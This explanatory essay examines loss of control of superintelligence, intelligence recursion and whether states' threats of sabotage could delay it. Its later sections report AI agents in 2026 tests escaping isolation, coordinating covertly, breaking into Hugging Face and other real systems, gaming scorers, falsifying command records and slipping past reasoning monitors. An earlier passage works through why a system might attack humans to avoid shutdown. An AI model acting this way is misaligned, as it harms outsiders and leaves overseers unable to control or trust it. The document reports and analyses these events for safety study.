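# Loss of control of superintelligence, and whether deterrence between states could delay it

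## What superintelligence, loss of control and deterrence mean

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but some of the world's most powerful companies are trying to. People fear that humans might lose control of such a system, or that one government might keep control of it and use it to dominate all the others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the fear of domination could reduce the danger of losing control, because states will threaten to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, and these threats will hold everyone back. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

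### Superintelligence and loss of control

Superintelligence would be AI well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. It would perhaps be "as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice". A program that beats every human at chess doesn't qualify, because it can do nothing else. No agreed test marks the point where AGI becomes superintelligence, which is a problem if states mean to threaten force over it. AGI could do AI research, and if populations of such systems designed their own successors without human help (an intelligence recursion), superintelligence might follow quickly. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement and production.

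Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or meaningfully direct an AI system or a group of them. Published definitions share this idea but differ in detail. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of scientists, uses a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

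In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared many such definitions and found no consensus. Authors disagree about whether control could ever be regained and how capable the system has to be. Some reserve the term for superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". If Russell is right, deterrence aimed only at superintelligence would not cover some dangerous systems. Stix and colleagues propose a scale instead. Deviations, at the bottom, do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. Bounded losses of control cause great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. A strict loss of control, such as human extinction, is permanent and as severe as possible. Most of the argument about superintelligence concerns the upper part of the scale.

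*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both active loss of control, the popular picture of a machine that fights its operators, and passive loss of control, in which people cede control without anyone taking it from them. For example, they might come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would do too much harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adds cases in which many AI systems interact too fast for a human to step in. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that AI could cause enough disruption for humans to lose control without any AI gaining it.

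Misuse differs from loss of control in that somebody still directs the system. A criminal who uses an AI model to plan a cyberattack gets what he asked for, and the harm comes from his purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a case that can involve both, in which a person releases a capable agent with an instruction such as "survive and spread". That begins as misuse and becomes loss of control once not even the person who released the agent can call it back.

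Loss of control differs from ordinary malfunction in that people can no longer put things right afterwards, whatever the cause. AI systems have cited non-existent precedents in legal briefs, but a lawyer can withdraw the brief, and nobody has lost the power to correct the system. Some definitions miss this distinction. A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal counts as loss of control any scenario in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that includes many software bugs. Stix and colleagues worry that loose usage will lead people to raise false alarms, but they also argue that a pure malfunction could set off a real loss of control if the faulty system already had enough capability, access and authority.

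### Misalignment

The cause of loss of control that researchers discuss most is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims other than those its developers intended. Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A person or a program scores the model's outputs, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. For example, developers who want a chatbot to give true and useful answers may reward answers that users approve of, because truth is hard to check. But users like to hear that they are right, so a flattering answer can score as well as an accurate one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that a chatbot trained this way can learn to pander to each user's opinions. This can happen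 without anyone intending it and without any fault in the training process.

An AI system can learn the wrong behavior even when it is scored correctly during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading models have, so most researchers on the subject study whether a system behaves as its makers intended. They can do this without taking a view on whether the system is conscious.

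Misalignment alone does not amount to loss of control. A pandering chatbot is misaligned, but its maker can still retrain or withdraw it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for active loss of control. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, have a propensity to use them that way, and be deployed where it has the opportunity to do so. Passive loss of control may not require misalignment, since people can come to depend on machines that do exactly as they are told.

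### Deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging a rival from an act by making the rival expect that it would fail or bring too much harm in return. Strategists have distinguished between these two approaches since around 1960. Deterrence by denial lowers the rival's chance of success, for example by stationing enough troops beside a border to stop an invasion. The Royal Australian Navy's *Deterrence by Denial* (2025) quotes an early definition of it as "having the capability to deny the other party any gains". Deterrence by punishment threatens harm elsewhere, so the invasion might succeed, but the invader would have its cities bombed or lose trade.

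Many theorists think denial is more convincing than punishment. A rival can count troops, but it must guess whether the other side would later carry out a threat to punish, since doing so may hurt both. Most real strategies combine denial and punishment. Sabotaging an AI project would mainly be denial, because a crippled project would not produce a superintelligence, but it would also punish the owner, who would lose a great deal of money and hardware.

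Either form of deterrence requires that the deterring state can do what it threatens, and that its rival knows which act would bring the response and believes the state would carry it out. That act is easy to identify when it is crossing a border. PolicyEd's *Deterrence By Denial*, a short teaching page on Taiwan, bases effective deterrence on clearly communicated consequences and a perceived willingness to follow through. Perception matters because a state with both the means and the resolve can still fail to deter if its rival misreads either.

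Deterrence can also fail when a government thinks the alternatives to the forbidden act are worse. Japan's leaders went to war with the United States in 1941 despite strong evidence that they were likely to lose. Threats work best when a rival has a tolerable way to back down, and they can provoke a frightened rival into the attack they were meant to prevent.

The best-known case of deterrence is nuclear. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force, for instance from submarines that the attacker cannot find. When both sides have this capability, neither can strike first without being devastated in return. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, and Hendrycks and colleagues named their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after it. The analogy is imperfect because nuclear retaliation comes after an attack,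 while sabotage would have to come before the superintelligence was finished, since a state that waited might no longer be able to respond effectively.

Sabotage would therefore be a kind of prevention, which means using force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming a greater threat later. Preemption answers an attack that appears imminent. The usual example is Israel's opening air strikes in the Six-Day War of 1967, because Israel expected its neighbours to attack very soon. The United States considered prevention in the early 1960s, when it weighed crippling China's nuclear programme before the programme could produce a threat. A state has a much stronger legal case for striking first when an attack is imminent, and a rival's data centre is not an imminent attack, however advanced the model inside it. One could reply that if superintelligence were only weeks away, there might be no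 later chance to act, which gives prevention some of preemption's urgency. Even then, the state that struck would be acting on a forecast of what the technology could do and how its owner would use it.

### The claim and its three parts

Hendrycks and colleagues put the claim in March 2025 with some caution. Because states can spy on and sabotage one another's AI projects fairly easily, they argued, the result may be "a stalemate that postpones the emergence of superintelligence". They expect the same stalemate to curtail many loss-of-control scenarios and to frustrate attempts at a strategic monopoly, their term for one state's complete dominance over the rest. They do not expect it to last for decades. The claim bundles together three questions, and the answers could easily differ:

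1. Would threats of sabotage delay the development of superintelligence?
2. Would a delay lower the risk of losing control?
3. Could the threats themselves raise that risk?

Deterrence can delay superintelligence only if a government can notice that a rival is approaching it, can stop the rival, and can convince the rival of this in advance. If the threats are not convincing, the states are left in a race. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: a rival may win it, it may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the technology as competitors cut back on safety. On that view, rivalry is a large part of the problem, but the sabotage proposal assumes that rivalry can also restrain states.

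If the threats work, the extra years help if researchers use them to make AI systems easier to control, or if governments use them to agree on limits and ways of checking them. If the time goes unused, the delay achieves little and might let more competitors catch up. Passive loss of control is a particular problem because it could keep growing throughout the standoff. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how competition could push companies and armies into handing one decision after another to AI. Yet their strategy also calls for states to strengthen their economies with AI, adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into military command, all of which would continue even if superintelligence projects were halted.

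The threats could also do harm even if they cause some delay. A government that expects sabotage has reason to hide its project, and outsiders cannot check the safety of a project they do not know about. It also has reason to hurry, perhaps by skipping tests, to finish before the sabotage happens. Sabotage could also escalate into war, which would be a catastrophe in itself and would make it harder to develop superintelligence carefully. If these effects were large enough, they could make loss of control more likely even if the standoff delayed superintelligence by several years.

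The evidence is indirect, because none of it comes from observing a superintelligence. It includes analyses of the incentives, mathematical models of some of them, and past crises in which states threatened or attacked one another's weapons programmes. It also includes war games in which people play governments, studies of how current AI systems act in experiments and in use, and the record of what governments and companies had done by December 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, judges that current systems still lack the capabilities for a full loss of control, and it calls the assessment of that risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Experts accordingly disagree widely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some consider even human extinction a plausible outcome, while others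 think AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

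## How control of a superintelligent system could be lost

Nobody has seen a superintelligence escape human control, so the argument that one could rests on scenarios. A good scenario sets out the steps clearly enough for critics to look for the weakest one, but it doesn't give a probability. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three scenarios. Companies and armies could hand decisions to AI until taking them back would be too damaging. One person could release a dangerous agent. Or AI systems could take over AI research and improve faster than anyone can make them safe.

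### Gradual dependence

Control could be lost gradually, starting with ordinary competition. A firm lets AI write emails and handle paperwork because that is cheaper. Later AI runs projects, then departments, then supply chains too complicated for any human manager to follow. Rivals that keep human managers react more slowly and lose business, so they automate too. Once most firms work at this speed, a person who checks every decision slows everyone down, and the obvious remedy is to use more AI. Armies face the same pressure, because one without automated defences might lose to one that has them.

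Hendrycks and colleagues think this could become irreversible. People would lose the skills they need to take over again, and stopping the systems would cut off their livelihoods. Each step would have looked sensible at the time, and nobody would have seized power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others, who call the process gradual disempowerment. They expect the danger to come from interactions between parts of society, "each individually moving away from human influence and control".

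Hendrycks and colleagues compare such an economy to the power grid, which nobody can switch off without doing immense damage. But engineers still decide how the grid runs, and they can repair or redesign it. Dependence becomes loss of control only if people also stop understanding the decisions well enough to change them. People could lose that understanding of a supply chain that AI has rearranged thousands of times. They may also push back before it gets that far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This is weak evidence that people would resist dependence on AI, because opposing a building next door is easier than giving up a system that earns money, but it does show that people sometimes resist economic pressure.

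### A lone releaser

A user has already instructed an AI agent called ChaosGPT to cause harm, but it achieved nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues ask how a far more capable agent might carry out an instruction to survive and spread. It could steal money by hacking, which has earned North Korea billions of dollars. It could then run copies of itself in many data centres, so that shutting down one would not stop the others, and blackmail people who got in its way. In the most extreme scenario, it takes over robots and uses them to spread biological weapons, leaving nobody able to resist.

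Each of these steps has to succeed against opponents who also have AI. A lone releaser would probably have a weaker model than the leading companies and governments, unless somebody stole or leaked one of the best. The scenario is more plausible if attack is easier than defence. Hendrycks and colleagues think it often is, because a new virus can spread long before anyone finds a cure, and the operators of power and water systems sometimes leave known software flaws unrepaired for years.

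### Intelligence recursion

AI already does part of AI research, but people still direct it. In an intelligence recursion, the research would continue without human direction. The mathematician I. J. Good described the basic idea in 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed humans at every such activity could design an even better one, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

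Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, completing more than three months of a person's work in a day. If its owner then ran 10,000 copies, together they would do as much work as a million people.

Hendrycks and colleagues suppose that a million AI researchers would speed up progress only ten times, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. In the decade up to 2026, AI went from beating a Go champion to doing much of a programmer's work. The tenfold figure is fairly cautious. If the company had 1,000 human researchers before, its research labour has grown a thousandfold, and a tenfold speed-up would mean that each tenfold increase in labour little more than doubles the pace.

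Recursive self-improvement need not become an intelligence explosion, in which AI far surpasses human ability in a short time. An explosion requires rapid improvement to continue over many generations. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of research on self-improving AI, notes that a few generations of increasingly capable AI designers would not prove that the process can sustain itself. A large gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner, and checking each new system may require more resources.

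### What would slow a recursion

The million researchers would soon run short of computing power. Each copy needs chips to run on and more chips to test its ideas by training trial models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went on experiments rather than on the final training of released models. If the number of chips stays the same while the workforce grows a thousandfold, most of it will be waiting for results.

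AI may also speed up some parts of research much more than others. If training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls only by about half, and further work on the cheap step barely lowers it further. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Recursive self-improvement might therefore produce systems that are brilliant at those subjects but mediocre at much else, at least for a time.

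Ideas also get harder to find. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In today's money, a billion dollars of research produced more than 40 new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so they needed far more money and people to keep up. If AI replaced human researchers, the remaining ideas would still be the harder ones to find.

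Cunningham and colleagues try to measure whether AI research can overcome these obstacles. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any additional people or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve

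Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. If the three multiply to more than one, each round of improvement produces a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues put the first at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, measuring capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The second must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. In practice, a model that scores one point higher on the index would have to raise research productivity by 15%.

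The actual figure has been about 9%. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic said AI had made them four times as productive, and the index had risen 16 points since the company launched its first coding agent. The engineers probably overestimated their gains, so the true figure may be lower. On these numbers, no self-sustaining acceleration was under way in September 2026.

This margin isn't very reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. Using that estimate in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% is enough. The threshold could also be higher, because research inputs may recently have grown much faster than threefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return on more capable AI has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

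### How far a recursion could go

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the mathematics of the most extreme possibilities. Economists often assume that AI capability, A, grows at the rate dA/dt = kAʳ. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If r is more than 1, it grows faster and faster and reaches infinity on a definite date. In a common version of the model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and r equals 1 + λ − β. λ measures how much additional researchers help, after allowing for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this version, r is more than 1 only if λ is bigger than β.

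Nobody expects AI to become infinitely capable, but even as an approximation, these equations leave out the time it takes to design and train each generation of AI, because they treat improvement as continuous. Ord calls this delay the generation time. If it never falls below a month, a year has room for only twelve generations, and twelve finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. A true runaway would need generation times that shrink towards zero. For example, if the first generation took two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many generations would fit into four years.

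Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could shrink that far, since designing a better training process takes months and developing new chip-making machines can take decades. Growth might instead speed up while machines replace human researchers, settle at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off, possibly well below the limits of intelligence if, for instance, good training data ran out.

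Thorstad is more sceptical. He thinks defenders of an intelligence explosion have not supplied the extraordinary evidence that such a claim needs, though he doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible. Fast growth often stops. A well-known model from 1960 had the world's population reaching infinity in 2026, but the United Nations now projects that it will level off at around 11 billion. David Chalmers, a philosopher who defends the idea of an explosion, argues that more intelligent designers build proportionately better designers. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer when the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that we can infer little about what happens after many rounds of improvement from one case in the earliest days of computing, when most of the easy discoveries had yet to be made.

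Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and similar measures of performance. But chess ratings are logarithmic, as Ord explains, and the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a given opponent. No one has shown which scale is right for intelligence, so it's hard to conclude much from the shape of the curve.

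The sceptics' arguments are strongest against the idea that an AI could become almost godlike within days, and much weaker against a tenfold speed-up. Thorstad illustrates the effect of bottlenecks with a program in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up without limit and the last tenth cannot be sped up. That program could run at most ten times as fast, which is the speed-up that worries Hendrycks and colleagues. Ord agrees that a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous even if growth never became explosive. Capabilities would probably advance faster than safety research, company deliberation and society's understanding. The leading project would also pull further ahead of a rival only a few months behind.

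It may be impossible to tell in advance which kind of growth will occur. Ord shows that whether growth runs away depends on its whole future course, so a few months of measurements can't confirm or rule out runaway growth. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

### Why nobody can safely rehearse the later stages

Engineers usually make a technology safe by testing it, watching it fail and fixing the fault. They can crash-test a car without endangering the city. But testing the tenth generation of a recursion requires building it, and if it can escape its developers' control, the test itself is dangerous. Tests of the first generation offer limited help because later generations may work quite differently. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a full-speed recursion would probably end in loss of control, even with the best existing safeguards.

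Physicists faced a similar problem in 1945, when some feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't test that on a small scale either, but they understood the physics well enough to calculate the risk. Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, had set the highest acceptable probability at three in a million, and the test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower. Nobody has a theory of AI that would allow a comparable calculation.

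Speed makes the problem worse. If a new generation now takes a year, a tenfold speed-up would cut that to about five weeks, and a safety team that needs a month to examine a model would barely finish before the next arrived. Errors could also accumulate. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on its developers' intended aims to the next, and nobody corrected mistakes, the aims would have only about a 61% chance of surviving 50 generations. Ord also raises the possibility that a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

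AI could also do safety research, which might close some of the gap. But the human developers would then have to rely on work by the systems they were trying to check. Hendrycks and colleagues compare controlling a recursion to steering a large institution that can drift from its mission. No fix is permanent, so people have to keep watching for drift and correcting it, which is much easier if they can slow the process down.

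### Why a superintelligence might resist control

According to the usual argument, a misaligned system would be dangerous even if its aim seemed harmless and it didn't hate humans or fear death. Most aims are easier to achieve with more money, computing power and influence, and a system usually can't achieve its aim if somebody switches it off or retrains it to pursue a different one. A system that plans well enough would therefore have reason to gather resources and prevent humans from interfering, even though nobody built it to do either.

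Humans need many of the same resources. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who observed that people contain "conveniently located atoms" that an AI might use for something else. It also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who thought an AI was more likely to wipe out humanity in pursuit of an unrelated goal than out of malice. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, gives a milder example in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A system that wanted to understand as much mathematics as possible might hack its way out of its developers' network so that they could not interrupt it.

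This argument has several gaps. It works best for a system with an open-ended, long-term aim. A system whose only goal is to finish a report by Friday gains little from taking over a data centre. Seizing power is also risky, so a system that can get what it needs by asking might do better to ask. Thorstad mentions a suggestion that more intelligent systems might also reason better about morality, given suitable motivation. But the motivation is the difficult part, since Brundage notes that although it is getting easier to build systems that know what people want, it is getting harder to make sure they care.

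The danger that a capable system will seek power depends on the aims it acquires in training, and on whether developers give it long-term projects and the freedom to pursue them. Companies have strong commercial reasons to do so, because an agent that can run a project for months is worth more than one that answers single questions.

Even a system that could achieve its goals alongside humans might attack them to avoid being shut down. Suppose its only goal is to keep running, and it estimates a 30% chance that humans will shut it down if it does nothing. Waiting gives it a 70% chance of survival, so attacking is the better choice if the attack has more than a 70% chance of success. If humans could convincingly reduce the chance of a shutdown to 5%, the attack would need more than a 95% chance of success. Humans face a similar choice. The more they expect an attack, the more reason they have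 to shut the system down early, which gives the system more reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues describe the same problem between states, which may strike quickly in a crisis because they fear a first strike by the other side, even when that fear is unjustified.

The trap is most dangerous when the two sides are fairly evenly matched. A weak system has reason to wait because it would lose a conflict, and an overwhelmingly strong one has little to fear. But a system that expects its developers to replace it soon might not be able to wait. Promises could help if both sides had reason to believe them, but humans have little experience making binding promises to machines and couldn't easily tell whether a machine meant to keep its own.

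James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that anyone can reason usefully about a mind so far beyond our own. In his essay for Perry World House, he calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" a placeholder rather than a definition. He argues that no defence can work if we assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow. For example, if someone proposes disconnecting nuclear command systems from outside networks, someone else can reply that the AI will brainwash the operators. Fearon calls this Calvinball, after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. Taken seriously, he says, this reasoning would justify destroying all AI research immediately.

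Fearon suggests asking what a superintelligence could not do. It couldn't predict a private coin toss, because it would lack the information. It couldn't reliably forecast a war years ahead. A brilliant weapon design would still need factories and thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. These limits count against scenarios in which an AI overpowers everyone at once, such as the robot scenario. They count less against gradual dependence, where people willingly build the factories and hand over the decisions. Fearon is also writing mainly about military advantage between states, and says he has no considered view on AI systems with their own agency.

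### How likely researchers think it is

The best-known large survey dates from 2023, when its organisers questioned 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In one version of the question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The question covers any catastrophe that AI might cause, so the answers include fears of war and misuse as well as loss of control.

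The 2023 survey also asked 299 of the researchers how likely an argument about the intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was 41–60%, the same as in 2016.

Later forecasts concern the recursion more directly. In August 2025, the research group METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) how likely it was that growth in a combined measure of computing power and algorithmic efficiency would triple its rate by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. Cunningham and colleagues, who report these figures, also cite Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own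 successor by the end of 2028.

Some of the newest estimates come from groups that don't represent expert opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, whose mean estimate beforehand was 50.5%. People who go to an event about extinction are likely to be unusually worried about it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a November 2026 study that asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the 2023 question. Almost all of them gave loss of control as the most likely cause. But the models were trained on much of the same human writing, so their agreement adds little to what people have already said.

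Individual researchers have given higher estimates. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no date attached. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown.

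These estimates are opinions about an event with no precedent, and nobody has a track record of predicting such events. They do show that serious concern extends beyond a fringe. Even the 5% median from 2023 is more than 16,000 times the risk Compton was willing to accept.

### Which routes a standoff could block

Threats of sabotage work best against a government that controls a project, can stop it and has something to lose. A project to start an intelligence recursion would meet these conditions fairly well. It would probably need large numbers of chips in big data centres, which rivals can find, and somebody could decide not to start it. But more efficient algorithms would make the project easier to hide, and rivals would have less time to respond if each generation of AI quickly produced the next. If rivals waited until research was fully automated, a dangerous system might already exist.

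Gradual dependence offers no such target, because it consists of millions of separate purchases and decisions, with no clear point at which a rival could say the other side had gone too far. A government is unlikely to threaten military strikes over something like another country's accounting software. The standoff might even encourage dependence in the armed forces, if states automated their defences to respond more quickly to sabotage.

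Someone who releases an AI agent alone has no large project for states to sabotage and may not care about retaliation. Other states could press that person's government to guard its models better, but Hendrycks and colleagues mostly assign this danger to nonproliferation, a different part of their strategy that involves tracking advanced chips, protecting the files that contain trained models and building in safeguards against misuse. A standoff would still help by delaying the creation of a superintelligence that someone could release. But a weaker agent might be dangerous enough, and more people could get hold of one as the standoff went on.

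## What AI systems have done so far

No AI system is known to have permanently escaped human control. But in 2026, four companies and a government institute disclosed that AI agents had attacked real people or organisations during tests without being asked to. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results without a person in between. An outside review of Anthropic's research gives some idea of how close an intelligence recursion might be.

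### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. One was a research model it never planned to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string of text as proof. OpenAI had left off the safeguards that protect its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

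Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents gained internet access that the company had meant to block, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

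At OpenAI's invitation, two staff members of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days at the company investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It also had other agents recruit volunteers to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn how the scoring worked. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of what the group did, even with a lot of time.

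The attack was also pointless, because the agents already had a cheat that would have worked. Within hours, they had found how to produce the secret string for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the string. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how to fool that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

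OpenAI found four kinds of misaligned behaviour: cheating for a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. In one case, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack.

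Some agents also falsified the record of what they were doing. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined show a false result for a command, although the cases METR found were small tests. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, wrote in a summary of the report that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and instead wanted to fool an automatic scorer. This is only partly reassuring, because people who oversee thousands of agents have to rely on the same records. The investigators couldn't read everything themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. For this they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

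### How OpenAI missed the warning signs

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the first message dates from 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking others for a file it couldn't reach. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

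The agents' activity knocked out the service on 4 July. Engineers took it offline, closed the weaknesses they knew about, and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response had not understood that agents were communicating with one another. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board.

Hugging Face announced the break-in first, on 16 July. It knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model the system used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected the two events the next day. By then, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for almost a week, and nearly eight weeks had passed since the internal team's first observations.

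OpenAI already had a system that searches models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that running the models with the instructions and software of its public chatbot could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for.

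Although the agents were told to hack and had few safeguards, their behaviour is still some evidence about AI in ordinary use, because they had started breaking rules during training on much more ordinary work. On 8 May, an agent with a spreadsheet to complete tried to break into an internal service because the files it needed were online. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model, and that the training had rewarded some of the cheating. Having few safeguards is also relevant to an intelligence recursion, which would probably use unreleased models inside a company, where OpenAI's safeguards were weakest.

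### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and it found that Claude models had broken into real systems in four sets of tests. According to Anthropic's assessment of September 2026, the models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also attacked outsiders, after it tried to abandon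 its task but couldn't.

Anthropic first thought these cases were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models often described their surroundings as simulated. It later changed its mind. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when researchers showed them individual pieces of the evidence. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real did little to change the model's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, favouring interpretations that let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. It found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

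The research model's decision to stop may have been lucky. When Anthropic restarted it from various points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real one.

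The earliest case happened in January, but Anthropic took about seven months to find it and missed it in a first search in July. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. Anthropic also tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. Another kind of monitor, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour. OpenAI's confidence in reading its models' reasoning may therefore depend on that reasoning being fairly candid.

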